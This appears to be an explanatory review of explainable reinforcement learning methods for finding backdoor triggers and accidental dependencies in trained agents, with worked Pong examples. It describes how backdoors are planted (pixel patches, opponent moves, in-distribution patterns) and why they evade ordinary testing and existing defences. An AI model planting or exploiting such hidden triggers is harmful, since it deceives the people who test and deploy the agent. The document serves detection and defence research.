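# Using explainable reinforcement learning to find hidden triggers and abnormal behaviour in trained agents

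## Trained agents, hidden triggers and the kinds of explanation available

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn higher scores. Researchers have used it to train programs that control robots and play Go, Dota and Atari video games. These programs usually use neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why it chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to explain these choices.

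One use of explainable reinforcement learning is to inspect trained agents. An agent can do well in every ordinary test and still depend on an input that nobody has noticed. An attacker may have planted this dependency, or training may have produced it by accident. Anyone who must vouch for the agent has to find the input, or at least establish that something is wrong.

### Agents, policies and returns

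The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is the world it acts in. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the field's key concepts, describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own. A state is a complete description of the environment, while an observation may leave things out. Papers often use "state" for both.

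The video game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, is a convenient example. The agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the observation is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and the agent has six actions, including doing nothing and moving the paddle either way. A single image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so the observation is not a full state. The reward is the number the environment returns. In the two-player version, which the Farama Foundation also documents, a player who scores a point receives +1 and the other player receives −1.

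A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In the agents discussed here it is a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode, of the agent. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

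Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point lost 60 steps from now contributes about −0.55 to the return. Training searches for a policy that maximises expected return.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the return they will get from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. In Pong, the estimate should fall when the ball heads for a corner that the paddle cannot reach in time, but the agent's prediction can be wrong.

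### Policies with a backdoor

Now suppose the Pong agent wins nearly all its games until a patch of 3×3 pixels appears in a corner of the screen, and then starts losing. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) built agents like this for six Atari games, including Pong. *TrojDRL* was the first demonstration that someone with access to training could hide such a rule in a deep reinforcement learning agent. The rule is called a backdoor, or a trojan in some papers, and the input pattern that activates it is called the trigger.

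Their results for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, show how hard the rule can be to detect when the trigger is absent. With the patch on screen, three backdoored agents lost a life after 20 to 26 frames on average, against 723 frames for a normally trained agent. Twenty frames is roughly the interval between two hits of the ball, so a triggered agent tended to miss the next hit. With no patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 frames on average and the normal agent 613. The standard deviations were all above 360 frames, so a tester comparing those averages would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

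Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a definition that covers most of the cases in the literature. Let x be an ordinary observation and f(x) the same observation with the trigger added. A policy has a backdoor if

π_backdoor(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x), and

π_backdoor(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x)).

The dot stands for the whole set of action probabilities. On ordinary inputs the policy is close to one that nobody tampered with, and on triggered inputs it is close to a different policy chosen by the attacker. An older formulation, which appears in *PolicyCleanse* (2022) and is still used in *PolicyGuard* (2026), has the agent follow a failing policy if the trigger is present and a winning policy otherwise. The approximate version seems closer to what an examiner will find, because a single network has no visible switch between policies. A user could easily spot an explicit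 "if triggered" branch in the program's code, but not a rule spread through the network's parameters.

Kiourti and colleagues defined the attack by its effect on returns. The backdoored policy should score about as well as a normal one without the trigger, and much worse with it. Unlike the other two definitions, theirs also requires that a *normal* policy score about the same with or without the trigger. This rules out ordinary fragility. For example, any agent would lose if the patch covered the ball, so the loss would not be evidence of a backdoor.

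A definition based on returns also has a gap, because the target policy need not be a losing one. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, so an examiner who watches only the score could miss it.

### What can serve as a trigger

The corner patch is the simplest kind of trigger and the least convenient for an attacker. Pong never draws such a patch, so someone has to insert it after the sensor records the scene and before the network receives the image.

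A trigger can also consist of another agent's actions. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained simulated wrestlers and runners to fail when their opponent made a particular move, which in all four games was standing still for a short while. The victim's winning rate fell by between 17% and 37%. Some of the lost wins became ties, so the rate of defeats rose less, by between 4% and 33%. They motivate the attack with a driving example, in which an attacker cannot make a landmark vanish from another car's camera but can drive a car in front of it. In Pong, the counterpart would be a left paddle that freezes for a few frames.

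Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, further distinguished in-distribution triggers from simple triggers. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern that can occur in the environment's normal observations, such as the ball at one exact height, speed and angle, while a simple trigger is a pattern that cannot, such as the corner patch. They demonstrated an in-distribution trigger in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The trigger was a set of lava squares forming a cross or a T. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern, and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

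Ashcraft and Karra expected such triggers to be harder to detect, since most detectors look for anomalies and a legitimate arrangement of lava is not one, but their paper did not test this against any detector. The later *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that in-distribution triggers can take more effort to build and be harder for a model to learn. However, an attacker can set them off by arranging the scene, without access to the agent's internal systems. The kinds of trigger also overlap, since an opponent who stands still is doing something the rules allow.

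An accidental dependency arises when training, rather than an attacker, makes the policy rely on an irrelevant or fragile cue. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these natural trojans and gives the example of an image model that associates cows with grass. Similarly, a Pong agent might rely on the score digits at the top of the screen. The formal definition fits such cases only loosely, because nobody chose a target policy. Comparing the agent with a normal one may not reveal the dependency, because a second agent with the same training can pick up the same cue.

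### Why control is harder to examine than classification

Much of the early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. The tester usually has a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures to check the classifier against. An agent that acts over time makes a series of decisions instead, and the tester has no fixed set of right answers for them.

A trigger can cause harm long after it has disappeared. Suppose the patch appears briefly at frame 100 of a Pong rally, the paddle drifts the wrong way, and the ball goes past at frame 130. The agent receives its −1 reward then, but the patch is gone and nothing in that frame explains the loss. *PolicyCleanse* reports this lag for triggered agents, whose reward drops noticeably only after several steps. Wang and colleagues' agents had a memory that carried over between steps, so they kept failing after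 the opponent had resumed normal play. A classifier's prediction can be explained from the input and the model's parameters alone. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this with an agent's decision, whose causes can lie in the agent's past or future, so an explanation often has to reach beyond the current step.

The agent's own actions also decide what it observes next. The probability of a trajectory is

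P(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

where ρ gives the chance of the starting state s₀ and P the chance of each next state. The policy π appears at every step. Two agents that differ slightly can therefore drift into quite different parts of the game, and small shifts in behaviour can grow into large failures. This hampers the examiner as well. Frames recorded from one agent are not a fair test set for another, and changing a single action in order to test an explanation changes everything after it.

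The average return, which most people would check first, can hide a trigger. Suppose an agent wins ordinary games by 20 points and loses by 20 whenever the patch appears, which happens in one game in a thousand. Its average margin is 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 20 = 19.96. A tester who plays 100 games has about a 90% chance of never seeing the patch. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) says that the malicious behaviour appears only under very specific conditions that typical evaluations do not cover.

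Kiourti and colleagues tried existing classifier defences on their own agents, with mostly poor results. One defence, activation clustering, sorts inputs by the activity they produce in the network's last layer, on the assumption that triggered inputs will form a separate group. The Breakout agent seemed to pick the same action for more than one legitimate reason, which broke that assumption, and triggered frames made up only 0.025% of the training data, too few to form a group. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that forces a given output. It recovered something close to the real patch when the backdoor forced one fixed action, but failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random. All the defences they knew of also depended on a short list of possible outputs, whereas a robot's joints take continuous values.

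### Questions an explanation can answer

Researchers have not agreed on how to sort explanation methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. An earlier survey with the same main title (2022) separates the features behind an action, the training experience behind a behaviour, and the policy's long-term conduct. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use four levels: features, time steps, training data and the model itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) sorts explanations by the question a person would ask, such as why the agent did this or why it did not do something else.

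Sorting explanations by the question they answer suits an examiner best. This section leaves out the question of how the training data influenced the policy, because someone who has received only a finished policy can rarely see that data, which leaves five questions.

- Which step mattered? Step importance scores each moment of a trajectory by its effect on the outcome, so the frames where the paddle began to drift should score high.
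- Which feature mattered? Attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an action or a value estimate, and drawn over the screen image the scores form a saliency map, which ought to light up at the corner patch.
- What would have changed the action? A counterfactual is an altered version of the input or situation, such as the same frame with the patch erased, on which the examiner checks whether the agent would have acted differently.
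- What simpler rule fits? A surrogate policy is a readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the original policy and may expose an odd branch about the corner of the screen.
- What does the network represent inside? Analysis of internal activity looks for units or directions in the network that respond to something specific, such as the presence of the patch.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. Which of these an examiner chooses to explain can affect whether they find a trigger. In Pong, the trigger patch in the corner might make the agent move the paddle the wrong way while its value estimate still tracks the ball. A saliency map of the value estimate would then show nothing unusual in the corner, and an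 examiner who looked only at that map would miss the backdoor.

An explanation can also be easy to read but false. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation or surrogate matches what the policy does. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual way to measure it, which is to remove the features or steps that the explanation marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls.

### Where the examiner starts

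The choice among these methods depends a good deal on what evidence already exists.

The most favourable case is when the examiner has recorded failures, such as trajectories from games the Pong agent lost. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from such recordings and narrows the failed episodes down to a few steps, then to a few features. The trigger probably appears somewhere in the recordings, but the examiner does not know which failures contain it, and some may simply be the result of bad play.

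Often there are no failures to study. A company downloads a policy, runs it, and finds that it behaves well. The examiner then has to search for a trigger that may never have appeared. *BIRD*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, addresses this case, starting with a finished policy, no knowledge of the attack and no access to training. It does assume a clean environment (a test environment known to contain no trigger), which Yuan and colleagues consider very hard to build for something like a self-driving car. *PolicyCleanse* assumes slightly less, only that the defender can run the agent in its environment and read the observations and rewards.

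In the remaining case, the agent is already in use. The examiner cannot return the environment to an earlier state and has to judge each decision as it happens or soon afterwards. *BehaviorGuard* addresses the case of a defender who has only the final policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. *PolicyGuard* also aims at step-by-step detection during operation. False alarms do harm here as well as missed detections, because they interrupt an agent that was working properly.

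### Scoring a detector

Methods that screen unfamiliar policies or monitor running ones usually produce a suspicion score. Researchers most often measure how good these scores are with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

For example, four backdoored agents might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean agents might score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. This gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one backdoored agent and one clean agent. The backdoored agent scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

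To act on the scores, the examiner also has to pick a threshold. Flagging every agent that scores above 0.5 catches three of the four backdoored agents but also flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four but raise the false positive rate to 40%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when bad cases are rare. If one agent in a thousand has a backdoor, a 20% false positive rate means that about 200 clean agents are flagged for each one that has a backdoor. False alarms are an even bigger problem in monitoring, because the detector classifies every step. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a false positive rate of just 1% per decision would produce 360 false alarms an hour.

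## Finding the time steps that decided a failure

Suppose the examiner has recordings of twenty Pong games that the agent lost. Each recording has hundreds of frames, and the mistake that lost the game may span only a few of them. Step importance methods score every frame so the examiner knows where to look first. The scores can come from the agent's own value estimates, from a model fitted to the results of many episodes, or from experiments that change the agent's actions.

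### The gap between action values

Let Q(s, a), the action value, be the agent's value estimate for taking action a in state s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the difference between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If a state has two actions with values of 5.0 and 4.9, the gap is 0.1 and the choice hardly matters. If the values are 5.0 and −3.0, the gap is 8.0 and the wrong choice would greatly reduce the expected reward. In Pong, the gap might be small when the ball is flying away from the agent and large when it is about to arrive.

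Amir and Amir used the score to make highlight reels. Their program ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states, each containing a high-scoring moment. Their user studies tested whether the clips helped people pick the better of two agents, but not whether they helped anyone diagnose a failure. Still, the score is convenient for diagnosis because it needs no extra training and works on a single recording.

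Its weakness is that the values come from the suspect agent. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise important states, and a backdoor could make this much worse. Suppose that in a triggered frame, moving the paddle up saves the point and moving it down loses it, and the true values are 5.0 and −3.0. If the attacker rewarded downward moves during training whenever the patch was visible, the agent might estimate 4.9 for up and 5.0 for down. The gap is then only 0.1, so the frame that decided the loss ranks near the bottom. If the agent instead estimated −3.0 for up and 5.0 for down, the frame would rank high, but the agent would appear to have chosen well.

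The gap is also sensitive to the number of actions, because one absurd action that the agent would never take can make an ordinary state look critical. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead measures how much knowing the action reduces the variance of the return, which equals the variance of the expected return across actions. For two actions worth 5.0 and −3.0, this is 16 if they are equally likely, but only 0.63 if the −3.0 action has a probability of 0.99. Weighting actions by a backdoored policy's own probabilities would therefore give a low score exactly where the trigger determines the action, a problem that equal weights avoid.

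### Fitting a model to the final reward

Developers sometimes release a policy without its value estimates. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) requires only recorded episodes with their states, actions and final rewards. It fits a model that predicts the final reward from the recording, then derives each step's importance from that model.

1. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the episode in order. It turns each step into a short list of numbers that reflects the state, the action and what came before. A small additional network turns the last of these lists into a summary of the whole episode.
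2. A Gaussian process assigns a number to every step. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs, much as one might estimate the price of a house from the prices of houses like it. In EDGE it has two parts. One compares individual steps, including steps from different episodes, and the other compares whole episodes.
3. A linear formula predicts the final reward from these numbers: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, plus noise. Here f₁ is the number for the first step and w₁ is its weight. For games that end in a win or a loss, a similar formula predicts the probability of each.
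4. The weights rank the steps. If step 130 has a weight of 0.8 and step 40 a weight of 0.05, step 130 matters more.

The basic version uses the same weights for every episode. This suits games that always unfold in much the same way, but a trigger might appear at frame 100 in one recording and frame 400 in another, and fixed weights for each frame number cannot account for this shift. Guo and colleagues suggest either looking for steps in a given episode that correlate strongly with the highly weighted ones, or replacing the fixed weights with a small network that computes new ones for each episode. Their main fidelity test used the fixed weights.

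In that test, they took the K highest-ranked steps of an episode and found the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the recorded actions up to that run, substituted random actions during it, and let the agent finish the game. The score is

log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in final reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower is better, because it means that a short run made a large difference. With natural logarithms, a 10-step run in a 200-step episode that causes the largest possible change scores −3.0. A 20-step run that causes half that change scores −1.6.

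EDGE scored best in Pong and in two games between simulated humanoids: a penalty shoot-out and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The competing methods also predicted the final reward with a neural network, but derived each time step's importance from it in other ways, such as from attention weights or gradients.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 games that the agent had won, used each method to select 30 steps that were important across them, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with the steps selected by EDGE and by 20 to 30 points with those selected by the other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it fell by 35 points with EDGE and by 29 to 34 points with the others, so the choice of method made little difference.

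Their experiment with a deceptive opponent is closer to the examiner's problem. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass faced a blocker that had learned to win by falling over, which somehow made the runner trip. In lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the blocker was falling. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods. Nobody had planted this weakness, but a backdoor triggered by an opponent's movements would look much the same in a recording.

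EDGE was less helpful with a lost game of Pong. It marked the last few steps, in which the paddle misses the ball. Anyone watching the game could have identified those steps, and the examiner still has to find out why the paddle was in the wrong place.

EDGE has nevertheless become a component of backdoor defences. SHINE uses it as its first stage, and *PolicyGuard* reuses its model.

### Randomising the agent's actions

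Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, experiment on the agent instead of fitting a model to old recordings. They train a second network, the mask network, which sees each state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. Its training minimises

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. It also gets a bonus or a minimum quota for replacing actions, since otherwise it could succeed by never interfering. After training, a step is important if the mask network is likely to leave it alone. In Pong, random movements do little harm while the ball is flying away, but can lose the point when it is about to reach the paddle.

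The absolute value in the formula matters for diagnosing failures. Without it, the mask network would be trained to win, so it would replace the agent's mistakes with random actions and mark them as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tested this variant on four weak agents and found that its explanations had lower fidelity than StateMask's. In the board game Breakthrough, the variant's return differed from the original agent's by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

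The evaluation of StateMask covered ten tasks, including Pong, Connect 4 and the strategy game StarCraft II. With the mask network active, the return differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% in the worst case. The evaluation then applied EDGE's fidelity test to 500 episodes of each agent, using the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of steps, and repeated it three times. StateMask scored highest on all ten tasks.

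In Pong, randomising the agent's actions at the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest reduced its win rate by 85 points. Using EDGE to choose the steps reduced it by 63 points, and using a measure that compares the best action value with the average reduced it by 36. Ranking states by their value alone, rather than by the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses, reduced it by 0.4 points. The differences between methods shrink as the tester randomises more steps. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, randomising 30% of steps reduced the win rate by about 62 points with StateMask and with both value-based methods.

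There are two reasons for caution about these comparisons. First, in You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's steps reduced the win rate by only 2.6 points in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but by 35 in Guo and colleagues'. The two teams chose the number of steps differently, but a discrepancy this large makes it hard to trust a paper's figures for competing methods. Second, the Pong agent won about nine rounds in ten, so most of the 500 episodes were probably wins. The average fidelity score is therefore weak evidence of how well a method explains losses.

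The few examples of losses come from the weaker agents. In a lost round of Pong, StateMask marked the frames where the ball was approaching and the paddle moved too far up. In a lost game of Connect 4, it marked the second-to-last move, after which every possible reply lost. Both explanations are more useful than one that identifies only the final event, such as the missed ball. *RICE* (2024) later used StateMask's explanations to improve agents whose training had stalled.

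### Explaining security agents

Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, return to fitting a model to recorded episodes, but calculate separate weights for each one. Their model predicts the final reward as

r = θ(x₀)g(x₀) + θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b

where xᵢ is a recurrent network's summary of the episode up to step i, and θ and g are further networks. The size of θ(xᵢ) is the importance of step i. Before ranking the steps, AIRS discards the half of the episode that correlates least with the final reward across episodes. This filter improved the results a good deal in a blockchain task, but a trigger in the discarded half could never appear in the explanation.

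Yu and colleagues ran tests in five settings: blockchain mining, a driving simulator, malware that alters itself to evade detection, and an attacker moving through two kinds of simulated computer network. They replaced the actions at the chosen steps with random ones, then divided the resulting change in reward by the change from doing the same at randomly picked steps. A ratio of 1 means the explanation was no better than chance. They used 500 episodes per setting and repeated the test ten times.

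AIRS had the highest ratio in all five settings, but in one network it was only 1.07, compared with 1.03 for HIGHLIGHTS. When the researchers randomised longer stretches, up to six steps in mining or 30% of the episode in driving, every method's ratio fell below 1. They suggest that a long run of random actions makes the agent fail at these tasks, wherever in the episode it occurs.

The most convincing result is that AIRS helped find two real faults in the reward of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's network attack simulator. In one failed episode, AIRS marked a step in the middle as the most important. When the researchers replaced only that action with a random one, the agent captured the whole network. In the original run, it had kept attacking machines it already controlled. This led the researchers to notice that the reward did not penalize wasted time and still gave points for attacks between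 captured machines. Fixing both faults raised the success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% in one network and from 80.5% to 92.5% in the other. Microsoft acknowledged the reports.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what the examiner must have before starting.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | The agent's action values and one recording | No training; the values at every step |
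| EDGE | States, actions and final rewards from many episodes | Fitting one model, after which scores are almost immediate |
| StateMask | An agent to query and a simulator to run it in | From 800 training steps for a simple balancing task to 80 million for StarCraft II |
| AIRS | States and final rewards from many episodes | 2 to 13 minutes to fit the model and explain 500 episodes |

EDGE and AIRS need wins as well as losses. If all twenty recordings ended in the same defeat, the final reward would not vary, so the model would have nothing to predict. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) describes a related method that does not need recorded actions but also learns from differences in return.

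If an examiner has a simulator and only a few recordings, a simpler option is to replay each episode many times, changing the action at a different step each time. This exhaustive search took Yu and colleagues about six days for 500 driving episodes, or about 17 minutes per episode. At that rate, twenty recordings would take under six hours. Yu and colleagues reject the search as too slow, as AIRS took 13 minutes for the 500 episodes.

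A careful version of this test would take more computation, because one random action may happen to be harmless. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces several consecutive actions with random ones and repeats the test until the average loss of reward is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. It calls this loss the true criticality of a state, and finds that measures needing less computation are often only loosely related to it. Such measures can still be informative. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used one to estimate how many random actions an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider could tolerate. The 5% of decisions with the lowest estimates contained 47% of the agent's losses.

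### What return-based scores miss

A step can predict a loss without causing it. In the earlier example of a patch at frame 100 and a lost point at frame 130, suppose that from frame 125 onwards the paddle can no longer reach the ball. Frames 125 to 130 predict the lost point very well, because every lost point ends with the ball out of reach. A model fitted to the final reward is likely to weight these frames heavily, although no action in them could have saved the point. To find the cause, the examiner has to work backwards to the last frame from which the agent could still have reached the ball, then look at what the agent saw there and earlier.

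A state can also be important because the agent acts well in it. Yu and colleagues made the agent act randomly in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often in the mining task. The reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three, where the agent had evidently been choosing well.

Tests that use random actions can also miss the steps where a backdoor is active. If the trigger already makes the agent act badly, replacing its action with a random one may barely change the return. Some of Kiourti and colleagues' backdoors made the agent act at random. With such a backdoor, a mask network could randomise nearly every triggered step without affecting the result, so StateMask would mark those steps as unimportant. If a trusted agent exists, the examiner would do better to substitute its actions. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that StateMask can miss good and bad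 steps that cancel each other out.

None of these methods was tested mainly on agents with planted backdoors, where the experimenter would know exactly when the trigger appeared. In their *BehaviorGuard* experiments, Yu and colleagues found that SHINE recovered visual triggers accurately but struggled with triggers made of a sequence of events. This result is for SHINE as a whole, so it does not show whether the EDGE stage caused the difficulty.

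None of the methods that explain the return can find a trigger that leaves the return unchanged. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally fast routes and earns 10 points for each delivery. A backdoor sends it past a particular door whenever a certain sign is visible. The return is 10 with or without the sign, so giving weight to the steps where the sign appears does not help a model predict the return. StateMask would instead mark the steps where any delivery could fail, such as passing through a narrow doorway. An examiner who already suspected the route could fit EDGE's win-or-lose version to whether the robot went past the door, rather than to the reward, but an examiner without that suspicion would have no failed episode to start from.

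## Finding the input features that drove an action

Suppose a step importance method has narrowed a lost game of Pong down to frames 100 to 105, where the paddle began to move the wrong way. Each of those frames still contains thousands of pixels. With good attribution scores for those pixels, the examiner could tell whether the agent was responding to the ball or to a patch in the corner.

### Gradient saliency

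The quickest way to score input features is with derivatives. Let f(x) be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for moving the paddle down, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The pixel's gradient saliency is the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. This requires the network's parameters, so it does not work on a policy that the examiner can only query.

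*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found that gradient maps of game-playing agents were generally poor. The paper's explanation is that following a gradient tends to lead to images the game would never draw, so the highlighted pixels may not match anything a person would recognise.

Gradients can also miss a backdoor's trigger. Suppose the score for moving down is 5 when the patch's brightness is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the patch has a brightness of 1, darkening it slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though erasing the patch would lower the score by 5. Real networks are smoother than this, but a strongly learned response can still be nearly flat at that brightness.

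### Blurring one region at a time

Perturbation saliency makes a larger change to the input and measures what happens to the output. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the current frame. Each pixel becomes a mixture of its original value and its value in a blurred copy of the frame:

new pixel = (1 − m) × original + m × blurred

The weight m is close to 1 at the centre of the chosen region and falls towards 0 further away. If the region contains the ball, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and removes its exact position from the network's input. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

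The score of a region is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

S = ½ ‖outputs before − outputs after‖²

Suppose the policy has two actions, and blurring the corner changes its raw outputs, which the network later converts into probabilities, from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1). The score is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (1.5² + 1²) = 1.625, and the probability of the first action falls from 0.88 to 0.38. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from raw outputs than from probabilities, but raw outputs can exaggerate a region's importance. If a blur changed the outputs from (2, 0) to (3, 1), the score would be 1 even though both probabilities stayed the same.

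The same formula works for the value estimate if the change in the estimate replaces the change in the outputs. The two maps often highlight different parts of the screen, so the examiner should draw both.

To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored only one point in every 5×5 block of pixels. Their frames measured 80×80 pixels, so each map took 256 altered frames. At that resolution, the examiner could use a map to find the corner but not to outline a 3×3-pixel patch.

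The method also alters only the current frame. The agents had a memory, so a trigger seen at frame 100 could still affect the action at frame 130 without appearing on the map for frame 130. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers shrank the memory's contents by 1% and measured the change in the policy. The change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They caution that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

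### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether their maps could expose an agent that did well for the wrong reason. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. One pixel lit up to show a strong agent's most probable action. They then trained new agents to imitate the strong agent, so the easiest way to succeed was to read the hint and ignore the game. Control agents had the same training, but with random hint pixels.

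After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps, however, showed that the agents trained with real hints depended on the hint pixels in all three games, while the control agents depended on the game itself. Of 31 students who watched a pair of Breakout agents, 35% picked the control agent as more robust from ordinary video, and 58% did so after seeing the saliency maps.

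This is good evidence that perturbation saliency can reveal a hidden dependency, because the researchers had planted it and knew the right answer. But the test was easier than finding a backdoor, because the hints were visible and useful in every frame, so any frame would expose them. A backdoor trigger is absent from almost every frame, and blurring the empty corner where it would appear changes nothing. To find a trigger this way, the examiner must already have a frame that contains it.

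The maps also helped with agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no sensitivity to the ghosts, so the researchers examined the reward and found that it included no direct penalty for being caught by one.

### Explaining only the chosen action

A saliency map of the whole policy highlights any feature that changes any output, even if it has little to do with the action the agent took. In a chess example from *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's whole position much worse.

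Their method, SARFA, attributes only the chosen action. It uses the agent's action values Q(s, a) and combines two quantities.

- Specificity, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's share of the total when the examiner alters the feature. The share is exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), where â is the chosen action.
- Relevance, K, is 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the alteration changes the relative values of the *other* actions. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

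The SARFA score is the harmonic mean, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either quantity is low.

Suppose a Pong agent sees the trigger patch and estimates values of 2 for down, 1 for staying still and 0 for up, so it moves down. Blurring the score digits lowers all three values by 1. The share of down doesn't change, so Δp is 0 and the digits score 0, although a map of the value estimate would have highlighted them. If blurring the patch instead lowers the value of down from 2 to 0 and doesn't change the other two values, the share of down falls from 0.67 to 0.21. Then Δp is 0.45, K is 1 and the patch scores 0.62.

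This design can underrate some triggers. An attacker could also make an agent fail by making the right action look bad. Blurring the patch might then raise up's value from 0 to 3 and leave down's at 2. The agent would now choose correctly, so the patch caused the mistake. But K falls to 0.55 because the relative values of the other actions have changed, and the patch scores only 0.48.

Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the pieces that mattered. SARFA's scores matched the players' choices better than two earlier methods' scores did. In a separate study, 40 club-level players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. These results are useful for teaching chess, but the tests favour methods that agree with human experts. An expert at Pong would call a trigger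 patch in the corner irrelevant, so agreement with experts is weak evidence that a method would find the patch.

### Sharing credit among several features

Changing one feature at a time can fail when two features carry the same information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses the example of a self-driving car that reads road signs. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Suppose the car turns right at the first junction if it can read either the arrow or the distance, and picks at random if it can read neither. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the car's action, so testing one feature at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

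Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by revealing the features in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change that occurs when it is revealed:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(features revealed before i, and i) − v(features revealed before i)]

Here v is the quantity to explain, given only the revealed features. If the arrow is revealed first, it raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the distance then adds nothing. If the distance is revealed first, it causes the same rise and the arrow adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The values always add up to the total change, in this case 0.5.

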